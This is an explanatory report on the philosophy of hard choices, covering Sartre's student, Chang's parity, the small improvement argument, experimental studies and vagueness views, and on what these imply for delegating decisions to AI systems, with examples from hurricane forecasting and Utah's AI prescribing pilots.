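# Hard choices and the limits of algorithmic decision-making: when people must be consulted

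## What a hard choice is, and what it means to delegate one

Several philosophers define a hard choice as one in which each option is better in some respect that matters and neither seems at least as good as the other overall. People face such choices about careers and families, and governments face them about matters like how to share scarce medical care. Computers now inform, shape or make a growing number of both personal and government decisions. Some philosophers hold that hard choices are the ones people should make themselves.

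The best-known example comes from Jean-Paul Sartre's lecture *Existentialism Is a Humanism* (1946). During the Second World War, a pupil asked Sartre for advice on whether to leave for England and join the Free French Forces or stay and help his mother to live. His elder brother had died in the German offensive of 1940, and he wanted to avenge him. His father leaned towards collaboration with the Germans, and his mother, who lived alone with him, had no other consolation. Staying was sure to help her, but only her. Leaving could help a whole nation, but he might be held in a Spanish camp on the way or be given office paperwork for the rest of the war.

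Sartre considered the guides that the student might have used and found that none of them settled the matter. Under Christian charity, the student should love his neighbour, but that neighbour could be his mother or his countrymen. Both options conflicted with Kant's rule against treating people as means, since the student would risk using the soldiers if he stayed and his mother if he left. The student proposed to go by the strength of his love for her, but Sartre objected that he could measure that love only by staying. Advice couldn't settle the matter either, because a man who consults a priest has already chosen one who supports the resistance or the collaboration, and knows roughly what he will hear. Sartre's own answer was "You are free, therefore choose". His point about advisers matters for the rest of this report because delegating a decision is itself a decision, and the person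 who delegates is responsible for that choice.

Ruth Chang, the philosopher whose work most of the writers discussed here either build on or argue with, gives a more exact description. In a hard choice between two options, according to Chang (2017), in *Hard Choices*:

1. one option is better in some relevant respects;
2. the other is better in other relevant respects;
3. neither seems to be at least as good as the other overall.

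The student's case fits because staying is better in that the good it does is more certain, going is better in that it serves a larger cause, and neither advantage plainly outweighs the other. The word "seems" in the third line lets people agree that a choice is hard while disagreeing about why, as Chang and Sartre do. As Chang reads him, Sartre thought that the young man had no reasons for either course until he chose. Chang herself thinks that a person in his position has good reasons on both sides, but that these reasons run out before they settle the choice.

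### Choices that are difficult in other ways

In everyday speech, "hard" covers more than this and often just means "important". But Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, points out that marrying the person one loves is a big decision and need not be a hard one, while choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Ethiopia can be hard although little is at stake. Chang's own list of possible hard choices even includes hairstyles and toaster ovens. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, compares Sartre's student with a traveller torn between Lisbon, which is cheaper, and Barcelona, which has Gaudí's buildings. Wang finds the same structure in both cases, but thinks that tossing a coin would be fine for the traveller and inappropriate for the student.

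What makes a decision big therefore needs a separate explanation. The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit used the word "opting" for decisions that transform the person who makes them, cannot be undone, and leave the person still affected by the alternatives they rejected. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) applies the idea to AI systems and argues that they can give people the appearance of a momentous choice while weakening their capacity to make one. The student was opting as well as facing a hard choice, which is probably why his case holds people's attention so much more than the traveller's.

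Some decisions are agonising even though the person knows which option is better. Chang's example is cutting off one's own arm to stay alive, and Goodman's is ending a relationship that one knows should end. The person lacks the nerve to act, or the willingness to bear the loss.

In other cases the chooser lacks only facts. An investor hesitating between two stocks knows he wants the higher return, and would stop hesitating if he could see next year's prices. Goodman's test is whether a choice would still be difficult for someone who knew everything relevant to it, and the investor's would not be. Sartre's student also lacked facts, since he could not tell whether he would ever reach the fighting. But Wang judges that the student's choice would have stayed hard even if he could have predicted exactly what he would contribute to the war and how his mother would fare without him. Wang is relying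 on intuition here, though a widely shared one. A minority of philosophers reject it and hold that hard choices are always a matter of ignorance, including ignorance about what matters more.

### The terms of comparison

When one option is better than another, it is better in some respect. Chang calls the respect that matters in a given comparison the covering consideration. It might be tastiness when someone orders dessert, or merit as a candidate when someone fills a post. The same two options can be easy to compare under one covering consideration and hard under another. For example, law may clearly be better than philosophy as a source of income, but it may still be hard to decide which would be the better career for a particular person.

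Philosophers who take hard choices seriously mostly think that two options can be unranked, meaning that neither is better and yet they are not equally good. The usual assumption is that, given a covering consideration, one option must be better than the other, worse, or equally good. Weights behave this way, since one parcel must be heavier than another, lighter, or just as heavy. If values do too, then two options are equally good whenever neither is better, and a coin toss is enough to choose between them. The main argument for unranked options is that slightly improving one option often fails to settle the choice, although it should if the two had been equally good. Chang calls the relation that she thinks holds in such cases parity.

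The terminology in this area is inconsistent. Wang calls unranked options "incommensurable". Chang reserves the word for things that have no common unit of measurement, though such things can often still be ranked.

In decision theory, the formal study of rational choice, the counterpart to the three relations is completeness, the assumption that for any two options a person prefers the first, prefers the second, or is indifferent between them. The person doesn't have to be able to explain the preference.

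Engineers usually specify a machine's goal in a way that builds in completeness. They write an objective function, a rule that gives each possible outcome a single number, and the machine searches for the outcome with the highest number or, if the numbers stand for costs, the lowest. In Wang's description of a self-driving car, the planning software compares several possible paths at every moment. It scores each one for safety, comfort, progress, lane position and energy use, multiplies each score by a weight that engineers have set, adds up the results and takes the path with the lowest total.

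Suppose that path A has a risk score of 2 and a delay score of 6, path B has a risk score of 4 and a delay score of 3, and the car takes the path with the lower weighted total. If risk counts double, A's total is 2 × 2 + 6 = 10 and B's is 2 × 4 + 3 = 11, so the car takes A. If risk and delay count the same, A's total is 8 and B's is 7, so the car takes B. One total must be larger than, smaller than or equal to the other, so a function of this kind cannot leave a pair of paths unranked.

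### Degrees of delegation

"Leaving a decision to a machine" can mean several things, and people who object to one may be content with another. Engineers have graded the possibilities for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for remotely operated undersea equipment. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng et al., 2025) proposes five levels for AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks. The levels run from a user who directs every action to a user who can only watch. A coarser scale is enough for hard choices: a machine can inform, recommend, act unless someone stops it, or decide alone.

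Hurricane forecasting is a current example of a machine that informs people's decisions. The US National Hurricane Center has used AI models since June 2025. KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026) reports that when Hurricane Isaias approached in the autumn of 2026, conventional models at first forecast a track towards Louisiana, while Google DeepMind's model correctly forecast one towards the Florida Panhandle from the start. The forecasters still blend several models and decide for themselves what to tell the public. One reason is that a single model's predicted track can shift from one run to the next, according to a senior official at the center quoted in The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*. This division of labour is natural, because deciding how many people to alarm over a storm that may miss them takes more than a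 factual prediction of where it will land, which can be checked within days.

A machine that recommends goes further and names an option, which takes effect only if a person approves it. People often call this having a human in the loop. Utah has been testing it since January 2026 with a system from the company Doctronic that handles renewals of existing prescriptions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* requires a licensed practitioner to authorise every request in the first phase. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives the results after five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations and wanted more information about the rest. It passed the other 28% of cases to a physician without a recommendation.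 Handing a case over like this is called deferral. The reasons for it here, such as complications or a need for new laboratory tests, were mostly gaps in the facts. Nothing in the results suggests that the system was screening for hard choices in Chang's sense.

Other machines act first, and people can then intervene. OpenAI's Operator, an agent released in 2025 that carried out tasks in a web browser, worked roughly this way. Feng and colleagues place it at a level where user and agent share the work and the user can take control at any point. At the far end of their scale, the user has an activity log and can intervene only with an emergency off switch. In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang draws the same distinction for weapons, contrasting one that a person must initiate with one whose decision a person can only abort. The person in the second case is also said to be "on the loop".

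The self-driving car's planner picks one path after another, and nobody approves any of them. Other systems have made decisions this way for years, such as the algorithms Chang mentions that determine whether a bank's customers qualify for a mortgage. Some technologists want to forbid machines from ever replacing human decisions like this, but Chang thinks it is too late.

How much a decision is delegated to a machine depends on how people oversee it, which can change while the software stays the same. Another Utah pilot, in which an app from Nolla Health prescribes acne creams and gels, plans for such changes. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026), a physician checks the prescriptions for the first 100 patients before the app sends them, reviews those for the next 400 weekly after they are sent, and then spot-checks at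 least 10% each month. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) reports that refills by a third company, August AI, will also move from review beforehand to review afterwards. Delegation can also increase without a plan. A doctor who approves every recommendation unread has let the machine decide, whatever the rules say, and Feng and colleagues list meaningless approvals among the problems designers have yet to solve.

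### Three tests for keeping a decision with people

In *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?*, Kozlovski (2023) considers three ways to determine which decisions people should refuse to hand over.

Kozlovski rejects dividing decisions by their stakes, with machines choosing toothpaste and lunch while people decide where to live and whom to marry. He notes that we already let machines trade stocks, assess loans and drive cars, and that we tend to think machines should make some high-stakes decisions of this kind if the job is done properly. He seems right that high stakes alone do not disqualify a machine. If it makes fewer fatal mistakes than a human driver, the stakes are a reason to use it. The stakes may still affect how closely people should supervise it. Nolla's chief executive defends light supervision by saying that acne creams can do little harm, which would be a poor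 argument for supervising chemotherapy lightly.

Kozlovski rejects the idea that people should keep personal decisions and delegate those that call for impartiality. If there is a correct answer to which job would suit someone best, and a machine is better at finding it, Kozlovski argues, it would be absurd to ignore the answer just because the matter is personal. And some impersonal questions may have no correct answer, such as whether scarce medical resources should go to the patients who are worst off or to those who would benefit most. The second argument is stronger, because the first assumes that people want only the right result from a decision, and plenty of people would rather choose their own career, even somewhat badly, than have it chosen for them.

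On Kozlovski's account, whether people should delegate a decision depends on the structure of the choice. They can delegate it when there is a best option to be found, and should keep it when there is none, however large or small the decision is and whoever it concerns. He says it would be easy to write a program that names an option even when none is best, but he worries about what people give up when they follow it. Goodman makes the bolder claim that there are some choices AI cannot resolve, and some it should not. Both positions require some options to be truly unranked, not just difficult to rank. If one of the student's two courses was better, or if they were exactly equal, and he could not see it, the structural test gives him no reason to keep the decision from a machine that could.

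## The argument that some options are neither better, worse nor equal

Philosophers call the main argument for unranked options the small improvement argument. Chang illustrates it in *Hard Choices* with someone choosing between apple pie and lemon sorbet, when all that matters is which tastes better to her right now. She tries both, finds the sorbet tart and refreshing and the pie sweet and comforting, and judges that neither tastes better. To find out whether they taste equally good, she adds a dollop of whipped cream to the pie. The pie now tastes better than it did, but she still doesn't think it tastes better than the sorbet.

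She has made three judgements:

1. The plain pie tastes neither better nor worse than the sorbet.
2. The pie with cream tastes better than the plain pie.
3. The pie with cream does not taste better than the sorbet.

She judges that the pie with cream tastes better than the plain pie but not better than the sorbet. If the plain pie and the sorbet were equally tasty, the pie with cream would taste better than both. So the plain pie and the sorbet are not equally tasty, and since neither tastes better than the other, they are unranked.

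Swapping the sorbet for the pie requires a principle that Chang calls the Substitutability of Equality. If two things are equally good in the respect that matters, one can always replace the other in comparisons in that respect. A similar principle holds for weight. If two parcels weigh the same and someone sticks a stamp on one, that parcel becomes heavier than the other, however light the stamp.

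The small-improvement test is older than the argument. The decision theorist Leonard Savage used it in 1954 to tell preference from indifference. If a person is indifferent between two options, adding a small bonus to one should make them prefer it. In 1974 Ronald de Sousa used the test to show that a person could have no preference between two options without being indifferent. Raleigh quotes de Sousa's example in *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring*. A woman prefers neither her virtue to $1,000 nor $1,000 to her virtue. If she were indifferent, she should prefer $1,500 to her virtue, because she prefers $1,500 to $1,000, but she does not. De Sousa concluded that the alternatives were incomparable. Joseph Raz reached a similar conclusion in 1986 about a person who could have an equally successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist, and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong applied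 the argument to conflicts between moral requirements. Chang accepts the argument but thinks these writers drew too strong a conclusion from it.

### Unranked, incommensurable and incomparable

The lack of a unit that measures both kinds of pleasure may seem to explain the dessert case. Many values do seem to lack a common unit. Few parents would agree that a child is worth some number of beach holidays, and *Hard Choices* extends the point to everyday pleasures, since it is hard to believe that pie with cream is exactly 1.43 units more pleasant than pie without.

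Things that lack a common unit can often still be ranked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* gives an example from Greek mathematics, where the word "incommensurable" originated. No unit, however small, fits a whole number of times into both the side and the diagonal of a square, yet the diagonal is obviously longer. Chang compares a slice of apple pie with a lifetime's achievement. No unit measures how much each contributes to a person's well-being, but the achievement contributes more. *Parity and the Resolution of Value Conflicts in Design* makes the same point about public policy: nobody can count the units of justice, or "Justones", in two policies, but people can still judge that one is more just. Many easy choices also lack a common unit, so the lack of one can't be what makes a choice hard.

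The psychologists Walasek and Brown (2023) go further in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, arguing that everyday choices have no common measure of value. In their example, a university is choosing between two job candidates. One has an h-index of 62 (a measure of how much other researchers cite someone's work) and a teaching rating of 4 out of 10, and the other has an h-index of 40 and a rating of 7. Walasek and Brown hold that research and teaching share no higher value such as "academic quality", so it is neither true nor false that the first candidate's 22-point lead in h-index outweighs the second's 3-point lead in teaching.

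This seems too strong. If the second candidate had an h-index of 2 and a teaching rating of 5, almost any research university would think the first was better overall, without converting citations into teaching points. Chang (2002) explains in *The Possibility of Parity* that a covering consideration such as goodness as a career can be just a list of what matters, like salary, interesting work and time for family, and one career can still be worse than another with respect to the whole list. Walasek and Brown collect evidence such as the finding that what people pay to avoid pain depends strongly on how much money they have available. This suggests that people don't consult a stable scale when they choose, but it doesn't show which pairs of options are unranked.

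Like Wang, Raz uses "incommensurable" for unranked options such as the lawyer's and clarinettist's careers, and *Effectiveness analysis and value incommensurability* does the same with "incommensurable in value" for pairs like strawberry ice-cream and lemon tart. The revised entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies "incommensurable" to values such as liberty and equality, and calls two options "incomparable" when neither seems to be at least as good as the other. In the strict sense, two options are incomparable only if no relation of comparative value holds between them. Unranked options are incomparable in this sense if "better", "worse" and "equally good" are the only such relations. The small improvement argument rules out only these three, so it leaves open whether unranked options are strictly incomparable.

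### Could the judge be unsure?

The person with the desserts claims to know that neither tastes better. Donald Regan and Christopher Gowans object that a rational person in such a case could conclude only that she is uncertain how the options compare. Uncertainty would produce the same pattern of answers. Someone who can't tell which of two distant, differently shaped towers is taller will still be unable to tell after builders add a foot to one of them, but it doesn't follow that the towers' heights are unranked.

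Chang chose desserts partly to meet this objection. She argues that people have first-person authority over some matters, such as how something tastes to them right now. On these matters, a person's own judgement settles the truth, within a margin of error. In her earlier version of the case, with coffee and tea, Chang points out that the drinker already knows everything relevant to the comparison. A critic would have to say that one drink might taste better to her even though she could never find out, which is hard to believe.

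The philosopher Jeff McMahan suggested to Chang that the drinker might be unsure after all, because her memory of the coffee is fading by the time she tastes the tea. He said he had had this trouble with whiskeys. Chang answers that the example could instead use two dresses, one blue and one red, seen side by side.

That deals with memory. The larger problem is that someone can know exactly how two things taste and still be bad at comparing them. Chang allows for a margin of error, but the margin may be wider when someone compares pie with sorbet than when she compares pie with pie. If so, the cream could make enough difference for her to tell the two pies apart, but not enough for her to see that the better pie is now better than the sorbet. Her authority over taste solves this problem only if it extends to comparisons between very different tastes. Chang assumes that it does, which is plausible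 for desserts because it is unclear what fact the person could be missing.

The argument is much less plausible for careers. Chang concedes that a sceptic could accept it for coffee and tea but deny it for the questions people care about most, such as which career is better, which life would make someone happier or which distribution of goods is most just. People have no special authority over these questions. In *Hard Choices* she adds a weightier case in which they arguably do have that authority. A patient must choose between severe pain for a week and a moderate headache for a year, and may judge that neither would hurt less overall. This extends the argument to some medical decisions, but Sartre's student had no such authority over whether fighting for France was better than staying with his mother.

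Chang relies on careful judgement. She imagines a committee comparing two philosophers, Aye and Bea, by the talent they have shown in their writings so far. The members read everything, argue about it, consult experts around the world and conclude that neither has shown more talent. According to Chang, they have positive evidence that neither is better, not just a lack of evidence that one is. Someone who insists that one must be better, or that they must be exactly equal, has to explain why careful people so regularly get this wrong.

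But a sceptic can explain the committee's judgement as a failure to detect small differences. Kitchen scales that register only whole grams will consistently show the same weight for many things that differ slightly. Similarly, a committee that can't detect fine differences in talent will regularly find none, and its members may sincerely think they have positive evidence for their judgement. Chang's reply shows that this judgement deserves some credit, but not that it is correct.

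Chang's other reply is that people don't need knowledge to decide. In *Hard Choices*, someone on her way to work wonders whether she turned off the kitchen lights. She is fairly sure she did, and given what is at stake (the electricity bill, a little global warming and a morning meeting), it would be irrational to go back. Chang calls this level of confidence practical certainty. How confident a person must be depends on the stakes, so someone who wondered whether she had left her baby in a parked car would need to be far surer. Chang thinks people can be practically certain that two options are unranked, even on matters where they have no first-person authority.

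This reply is weakest for high-stakes choices because, as Chang herself says, practical certainty becomes harder to reach as the stakes rise. A person who is sure enough to act can also still be wrong. Practical certainty may justify someone in treating two careers as unranked, but Kozlovski's test for which decisions people should keep depends on whether the options really are unranked. Chang extrapolates from desserts to argue that careers can be. If desserts can be unranked for someone who has all the facts, then careers probably can be too. That is reasonable, since the variety that makes desserts difficult to compare is even greater among careers, but it is an inference from a small case to a large one.

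### Is the improvement of the right size and kind?

The person must judge the improved option to be better than the original. One more grain of sugar would make the pie sweeter, but she might not taste the difference. Chang's remedy is to make the improvement bigger, with two dollops of cream and a pinch of cinnamon if necessary. This guarantees that the new pie tastes better than the old one, but it also makes the new pie more likely to taste better than the sorbet, in which case the argument fails for that pair. The improvement must therefore be big enough to notice but too small to settle the choice. Such improvements seem easy to find when the options are very different, and one example is enough to prove that unranked options exist.

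The improvement must also bear on the question being asked. In another example, Chang compares a career in corporate law with one in philosophy, and improves the legal career by adding $1,000 to the salary. Stephen Schiffer and Richard Warner objected that the money might make it a better legal career without making it a better career. The judgements would then concern different covering considerations, and no conclusion would follow from combining them. In reply, Chang compares two legal jobs, one in public interest law and one in corporate law, neither of which is the better legal career. An extra $1,000 makes the public interest job a better legal career than it was, but not necessarily better than the corporate job. The objection does not apply to the dessert example, because whipped cream improves the pie's taste and the desserts are compared only on taste.

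Chang also has an abstract version that doesn't depend on anyone's verdict about a particular pair. She takes two very different careers and varies the salary of one. With a large enough raise it would be better than the other, and with a large enough pay cut it would be worse. She assumes that for careers so different, a single dollar can't turn the worse one into the better one. Then at some salary in between, the first career is neither better nor worse than the second. The two can't be equally good at that salary either, because then 50 cents more would make the first career better and 50 cents less would make it worse, so a single dollar would take it from worse to better. The careers are therefore unranked at that salary.

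The assumption about the single dollar is attractive, but it resembles a step in an old puzzle about baldness. Losing one hair never seems to make a man bald, yet a man who loses enough hairs ends up bald. Chang denies that her argument relies on vagueness in this way, and philosophers who disagree with her have used vagueness to develop a rival explanation of hard choices.

### Does the argument prove too much?

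Raleigh accepts the three judgements for the sake of argument and questions what follows from them. The Substitutability of Equality entails a form of transitivity: if one thing is better than a second, and the second is exactly as good as a third, then the first is better than the third. Raleigh points out that most presentations of the argument assume this form of transitivity and then reject completeness, the claim that any two options can be ranked as better, worse or equal. Someone could just as well assume completeness and reject transitivity.

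The reversed argument uses the same three judgements about the desserts. Neither the plain pie nor the sorbet tastes better, so by completeness they are equally good. The pie with cream is better than the plain pie, so by transitivity it should also be better than the sorbet. But it is not, so transitivity fails. The judgements therefore show only that anyone who makes them has to give up either completeness or transitivity. A defender of standard decision theory can keep both principles by denying, as Regan does, that a fully rational person would make these judgements.

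Raleigh shows that transitivity is contested, though it may seem too obvious to give up. The usual defence is the money-pump argument that someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A could be led to pay for a series of trades that leaves her where she started, but poorer. Opponents reply that a person who sees this coming can refuse to trade. Raleigh also notes that money-pump arguments for transitivity assume completeness, so they are little help in choosing between the two principles. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) reports that people's choices under uncertainty depart from both principles together, so actual behaviour doesn't settle the matter either. Raleigh has a weak intuition that transitivity is closer than completeness to the ordinary idea of choosing rationally.

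That intuition is easy to share in the dessert case. If something can be tastier than the pie but not tastier than the sorbet, it is unclear what it would mean to call the pie and the sorbet equally tasty. Raleigh is right that the argument doesn't refute completeness by itself. But his objection is less help to anyone who wants to keep a single score for each option, because scores obey both principles, so no assignment of numbers fits all three judgements.

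### Do people make these judgements?

The argument needs only one rational person who makes all three judgements, but Chang's reply to the sceptic depends on the claim that these judgements are common. Philosophers had long relied on their own intuitions to support that claim. Messerli and Reuter (2016), in *Hard cases of comparison*, ran the first experiments on the question, with participants from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks.

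In one study, 99 people imagined choosing between a successful career as a lawyer and one as an artist. They could answer that law was better, worse or neither. They then compared the artistic career with a legal career that had two extra days of holiday, and finally compared the legal career with and without the extra holiday. In the first comparison, 42 people said that neither career was better. Of those, 33 gave the same answer after the holiday was added, and 20 of the 33, about a fifth of all participants, also said that law was better with the extra holiday than without it.

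Another 97 people chose between jobs at two similar law firms. Most preferred neither firm at first, but 85% of those people preferred one once it offered two extra days of holiday. Only one person made all three judgements. Messerli and Reuter found a similar contrast in leisure choices, where the improvement was one dollar. Among people who preferred neither a weekly outing with friends nor weekly sport, 60% still preferred neither when the outing came with a dollar, and 71% of those thought the outing was better with the dollar than without it. When the choice was between two fitness clubs, 77% chose the one that came with a dollar.

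People clearly treat the two kinds of choice differently, but it is less clear that those who stayed with "neither" thought the options were unranked, because the questionnaire had no answer for being unsure. Messerli and Reuter reply that most people know well enough what an evening with friends or a session of sport is like. They also find it implausible that people who couldn't tell which option they preferred, only because the two were so close, would still be unable to tell after one had improved. The first point is fair, but the second works only if the doubt was slight. Someone who is very unsure whether she would rather be a lawyer or an artist will be just as unsure if one of the jobs comes with two more days of holiday.

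Messerli and Reuter also tested whether people regard such options as strictly incomparable. They asked 71 people who had ranked neither law nor architecture higher how many extra days of holiday, from 0 to 21, would make them choose one of the two. The average was about nine. Messerli and Reuter reasoned that if the careers were incomparable, people would be choosing on the basis of the holidays alone, so those who cared more about holidays would ask for fewer. They found almost no correlation (−0.07) and concluded that people were comparing the careers after all. This evidence is weak because people who love holidays should also need fewer of them to tip a real comparison, so we would expect a correlation on either view. The scale also didn't let people answer that no number of extra days would be enough.

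A follow-up study, *How Not to Characterise a Hard Choice* (Reuter and Messerli, 2017), complicated the earlier findings. It asked 151 people to name their own pair of drinks, events or university courses, then offered a 5% discount on one of the two. The table shows how many of those unmoved by the discount also said the discounted option was better than the same option at full price.

| Choice | Unmoved by the discount | Of these, made all three judgements |
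|---|---|---|
| Two drinks | 21 | 6 |
| Two events | 14 | 3 |
| Two courses of study | 29 | 17 |

Only 6 of the 21 people thus showed the full pattern in the choice closest to pie and sorbet. The other 15 said a lower price did not make a drink better, and their answers are consistent with thinking the two drinks were equally good. Reuter and Messerli suggest these people were sorting options into coarse groups, as a teacher sorts essays into As and Bs, and that 5% off a drink was too little to move it into a higher group.

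There are reasons not to count this heavily against Chang. When a separate group of 103 people answered only the question about the same option with and without a discount, 85% to 91% said the discounted one was better. The original participants had just decided that the discount was too small to matter, and they probably carried that attitude over to the next question. A discount also improves a drink's price, whereas the cream improved the pie's taste, so the experiment didn't test her example directly. Finally, participants were asked to name options for which they "could not tell" which was better, so their answers may reflect uncertainty, which the argument has to exclude.

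Reuter and Messerli suspected that the importance of the choice made the difference. They had people choose between two countries to live in, with an extra dollar a week in one of them. Among those whom the dollar didn't sway, 13 of 39 made all three judgements when the stay was for one year, and 22 of 42 did when it was for 25 years. The gap is in the direction they expected but could be due to chance (p = 0.084).

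Importance had a clearer effect on whether people would toss a coin. Some philosophers, including Chang, hold that a coin toss is appropriate between equally good options but not in a hard choice. Yet people for whom the choice was hard accepted a coin toss about as often as people swayed by the small discount. For courses of study, 15 of 29 people in the first group accepted it, compared with 14 of 25 in the second. When the choice was between countries, 75% accepted a coin toss for a one-year stay, but only 50% did for a 25-year stay. This difference matches Wang's contrast between the traveller and Sartre's student. These findings don't show that the people who accepted a coin toss were right to do so.

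All these people answered questions about imaginary choices. In *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues used real goods and let some participants pay a small cost to put off choosing. Those participants were generally more consistent when they did choose, and a model with incomplete preferences explained their behaviour better than standard rational choice did. Paying to wait suggests that a person isn't indifferent, since an indifferent person could pick either option for free. But people might also pay to wait because they are unsure.

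Adeney's *Motivating Mixtures* found less sign of incomplete preferences. The experiment was designed to separate three explanations of why people sometimes prefer to let chance decide between options. Incomplete preferences explained only a small share of the cases. The main explanation was stochastic choice, meaning that a person's choices vary randomly from one occasion to the next. Some people who seem unable to rank two options may therefore have a preference each time they are asked, but not always the same one.

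## Competing explanations of why some options cannot be ranked

Someone might judge that neither of two careers is better, and that a small raise in one would not change this. That judgment could have several explanations. The careers might be impossible to compare. They might stand in a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good. The word "better" might be too vague to decide between them. One career might be better, though no one can tell which. Or there might be several reasonable ways to rank the careers.

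Each explanation has its defenders. Which one is correct affects whether more research could settle a hard choice and what engineers would have to build into a machine that faces one. Much of Chang's case for involving people also depends on her claim that deciding by coin toss is wrong under her own explanation but acceptable under most of the others.

### Incomparability

Joseph Raz thought that options like the lawyer's and the clarinettist's careers are incomparable. Andersson and Herlitz quote his test for such options, a version of the small improvement argument, in their edited collection *Value Incommensurability* (2022). Raz recognised only three ways for options to compare, so he concluded that options that pass the test do not compare at all.

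Raz also argued that some of the most important things in life depend on incomparability. On his view, part of being married is refusing even to consider how much money an evening with one's spouse is worth. But this shows at most that people shouldn't make certain comparisons, which could still have answers. It also doesn't apply to two careers, which people compare without betraying anyone.

Chang objects that a difference in kind is not enough to make things incomparable. Mozart was clearly more creative than a hopeless sculptor, even though one wrote music and the other made sculptures. In *Are Hard Choices Cases of Incomparability?* (2012), Chang adds that Raz's view fits badly with what hard choices are like. She argues that a choice is justified by how the options compare. If so, people who agonise over incomparable careers are looking for a justification that doesn't exist and are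 mistaken about what they are doing. Raz's followers can reply that people try to compare their options because they can't know beforehand that the attempt will fail.

### Parity and the chaining argument

Chang agrees with Raz that none of the three usual relations (better, worse and equally good) holds in many hard choices, but she thinks that a fourth, being on a par, does. Options are on a par when they are very different in kind and broadly similar in value, but none of the three usual relations holds between them. Some philosophers reply that "incomparable" just means that none of the three holds. Chang asks them to imagine someone who recognises only "better" and "worse" and calls everything else incomparable. That person would have overlooked equality, which is more than a mistake about the meaning of a word. People who recognise only three relations could be making a similar mistake.

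This makes a fourth relation conceivable. To show that it exists, Chang uses what she calls the chaining argument:

1. Neither Mozart nor Michelangelo was more creative than the other, and they were not equally creative.
2. Imagine a series of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo, in which each is slightly worse than the last in a single respect of creativity. It ends with a very bad sculptor, Talentlessi.
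3. Mozart is comparable with Talentlessi, because Mozart was clearly more creative.
4. A small change in a single respect can't turn two comparable things into incomparable ones.
5. So Mozart is comparable with the sculptor just above Talentlessi, with the next one up, and so on to Michelangelo.

Mozart and Michelangelo are therefore comparable, although none of the three usual relations holds between them.

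Chang limits the fourth step to comparisons in which people can weigh a gain in one respect against a loss in another. Some comparisons follow a rule that forbids this. Many economists from the 1930s onwards believed that nobody could compare one person's well-being with another's, but they could still call one situation better than another if it was better for someone and worse for nobody. Suppose Ann's well-being is 10 and Ben's is 9 in one situation, while Ann's is 9 and Ben's is 10 in another. The rule makes these situations incomparable. But if Ann's score in the second rises by one point, both people have 10 and the second situation is better, so a small change in a single respect has made the two comparable. Chang concedes that one must check case by case whether weighing is possible, so Raz's followers can still say that it isn't in the hardest choices.

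The fourth step also resembles the step in the puzzle about baldness, where losing one hair never seems to make a man bald. *Heaps and Chains* (Elson, 2014) poses a dilemma for Chang. If "comparable" is a vague word, her argument is probably another version of that puzzle, and we shouldn't trust it. If the word is precise, the argument either assumes what it should prove or has no force against her opponents. A precise word has a sharp boundary, and someone who already thinks that Mozart and Michelangelo are incomparable will expect one of the small steps to cross it. Chang argues that comparability, unlike baldness, doesn't come in degrees, though she admits that this may not be decisive. The chaining argument makes parity a serious possibility, but it is unlikely to persuade anyone who already agreed with Raz.

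Laitinen and Sahlgren (2023), who defend Chang's view that such different options can still be comparable, point out that parity, unlike equality, is not transitive. In the dessert example, the plain pie is on a par with the sorbet, and the sorbet is on a par with the pie with cream, but the two pies are not on a par because the one with cream is better. Laitinen and Sahlgren expect this to make parity especially difficult for robots to handle. A program can't sort options into groups of equal rank and treat everything in a group alike.

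### Vagueness

According to Chang's *Are Hard Cases Vague Cases?* (2022), most philosophers who write about the subject favour some form of indeterminacy, usually vagueness. The best-known is John Broome, who sets out his view in a chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's collection. He starts by comparing a reddish orange with a range of colours running from pure red to bluish purple. Colours at the red end are definitely redder than the orange, colours at the purple end are definitely not, and for some colours in between it is unclear.

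Broome thinks "better" works the same way for Sartre's student. If getting to England were easy and the student could contribute a great deal, leaving would definitely be better than staying. If the journey were very dangerous and likely to fail, staying would definitely be better. Some versions of leaving between these extremes are borderline cases. Broome treats a vague word as a set of exact meanings, called sharpenings. One sharpening of "bald" might draw the line at 1,000 hairs and another at 1,001. A statement is definitely true if it is true on every sharpening. In a borderline case, "leaving is better than staying" is true on some sharpenings of "better" and false on others.

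Chang and Raz believe that for some versions of leaving, it is definitely false that leaving is better and definitely false that staying is better. Broome once thought he could rule this out with what he called the collapsing principle. Suppose it is definitely false that staying is better for the student, but not definitely false that leaving is better. The principle then implies that leaving is definitely better, on the grounds that it has the stronger claim and this is enough to make it better.

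Chang and Raz believe that there is a range of journeys for which neither staying nor leaving is better. If there were, then because "better" is vague, journeys slightly safer than those in the range would be borderline cases, in which staying was definitely not better but it was unclear whether leaving was. The collapsing principle implies that leaving would be definitely better in these cases, so they would not be borderline after all. Anyone who accepts both the principle and the vagueness of "better" must therefore deny that such a range exists.

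Broome now accepts Elson's counterexample to the principle. Elson prefers to spend his holidays in large countries, and size makes no other difference to him. China is definitely large, Ireland is definitely not, and France is a borderline case. Ireland is definitely not a better destination than France, but France might be better than Ireland, so the principle implies that France is definitely better. That can be true only if France is definitely large. Comparing France with China in the same way implies that France is definitely not large. Broome still thinks the principle may hold in ordinary cases, since Elson had to contrive an unusual preference to break it. Elson agrees with Broome that hard choices are cases of vagueness.

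Broome now relies more on a different argument. Suppose the student turns down a fairly safe route on Monday to stay with his mother. By Tuesday only a more dangerous route is open, and he takes it. Neither decision looks wrong by itself, but he has taken the more dangerous route when he could have taken the safer one.

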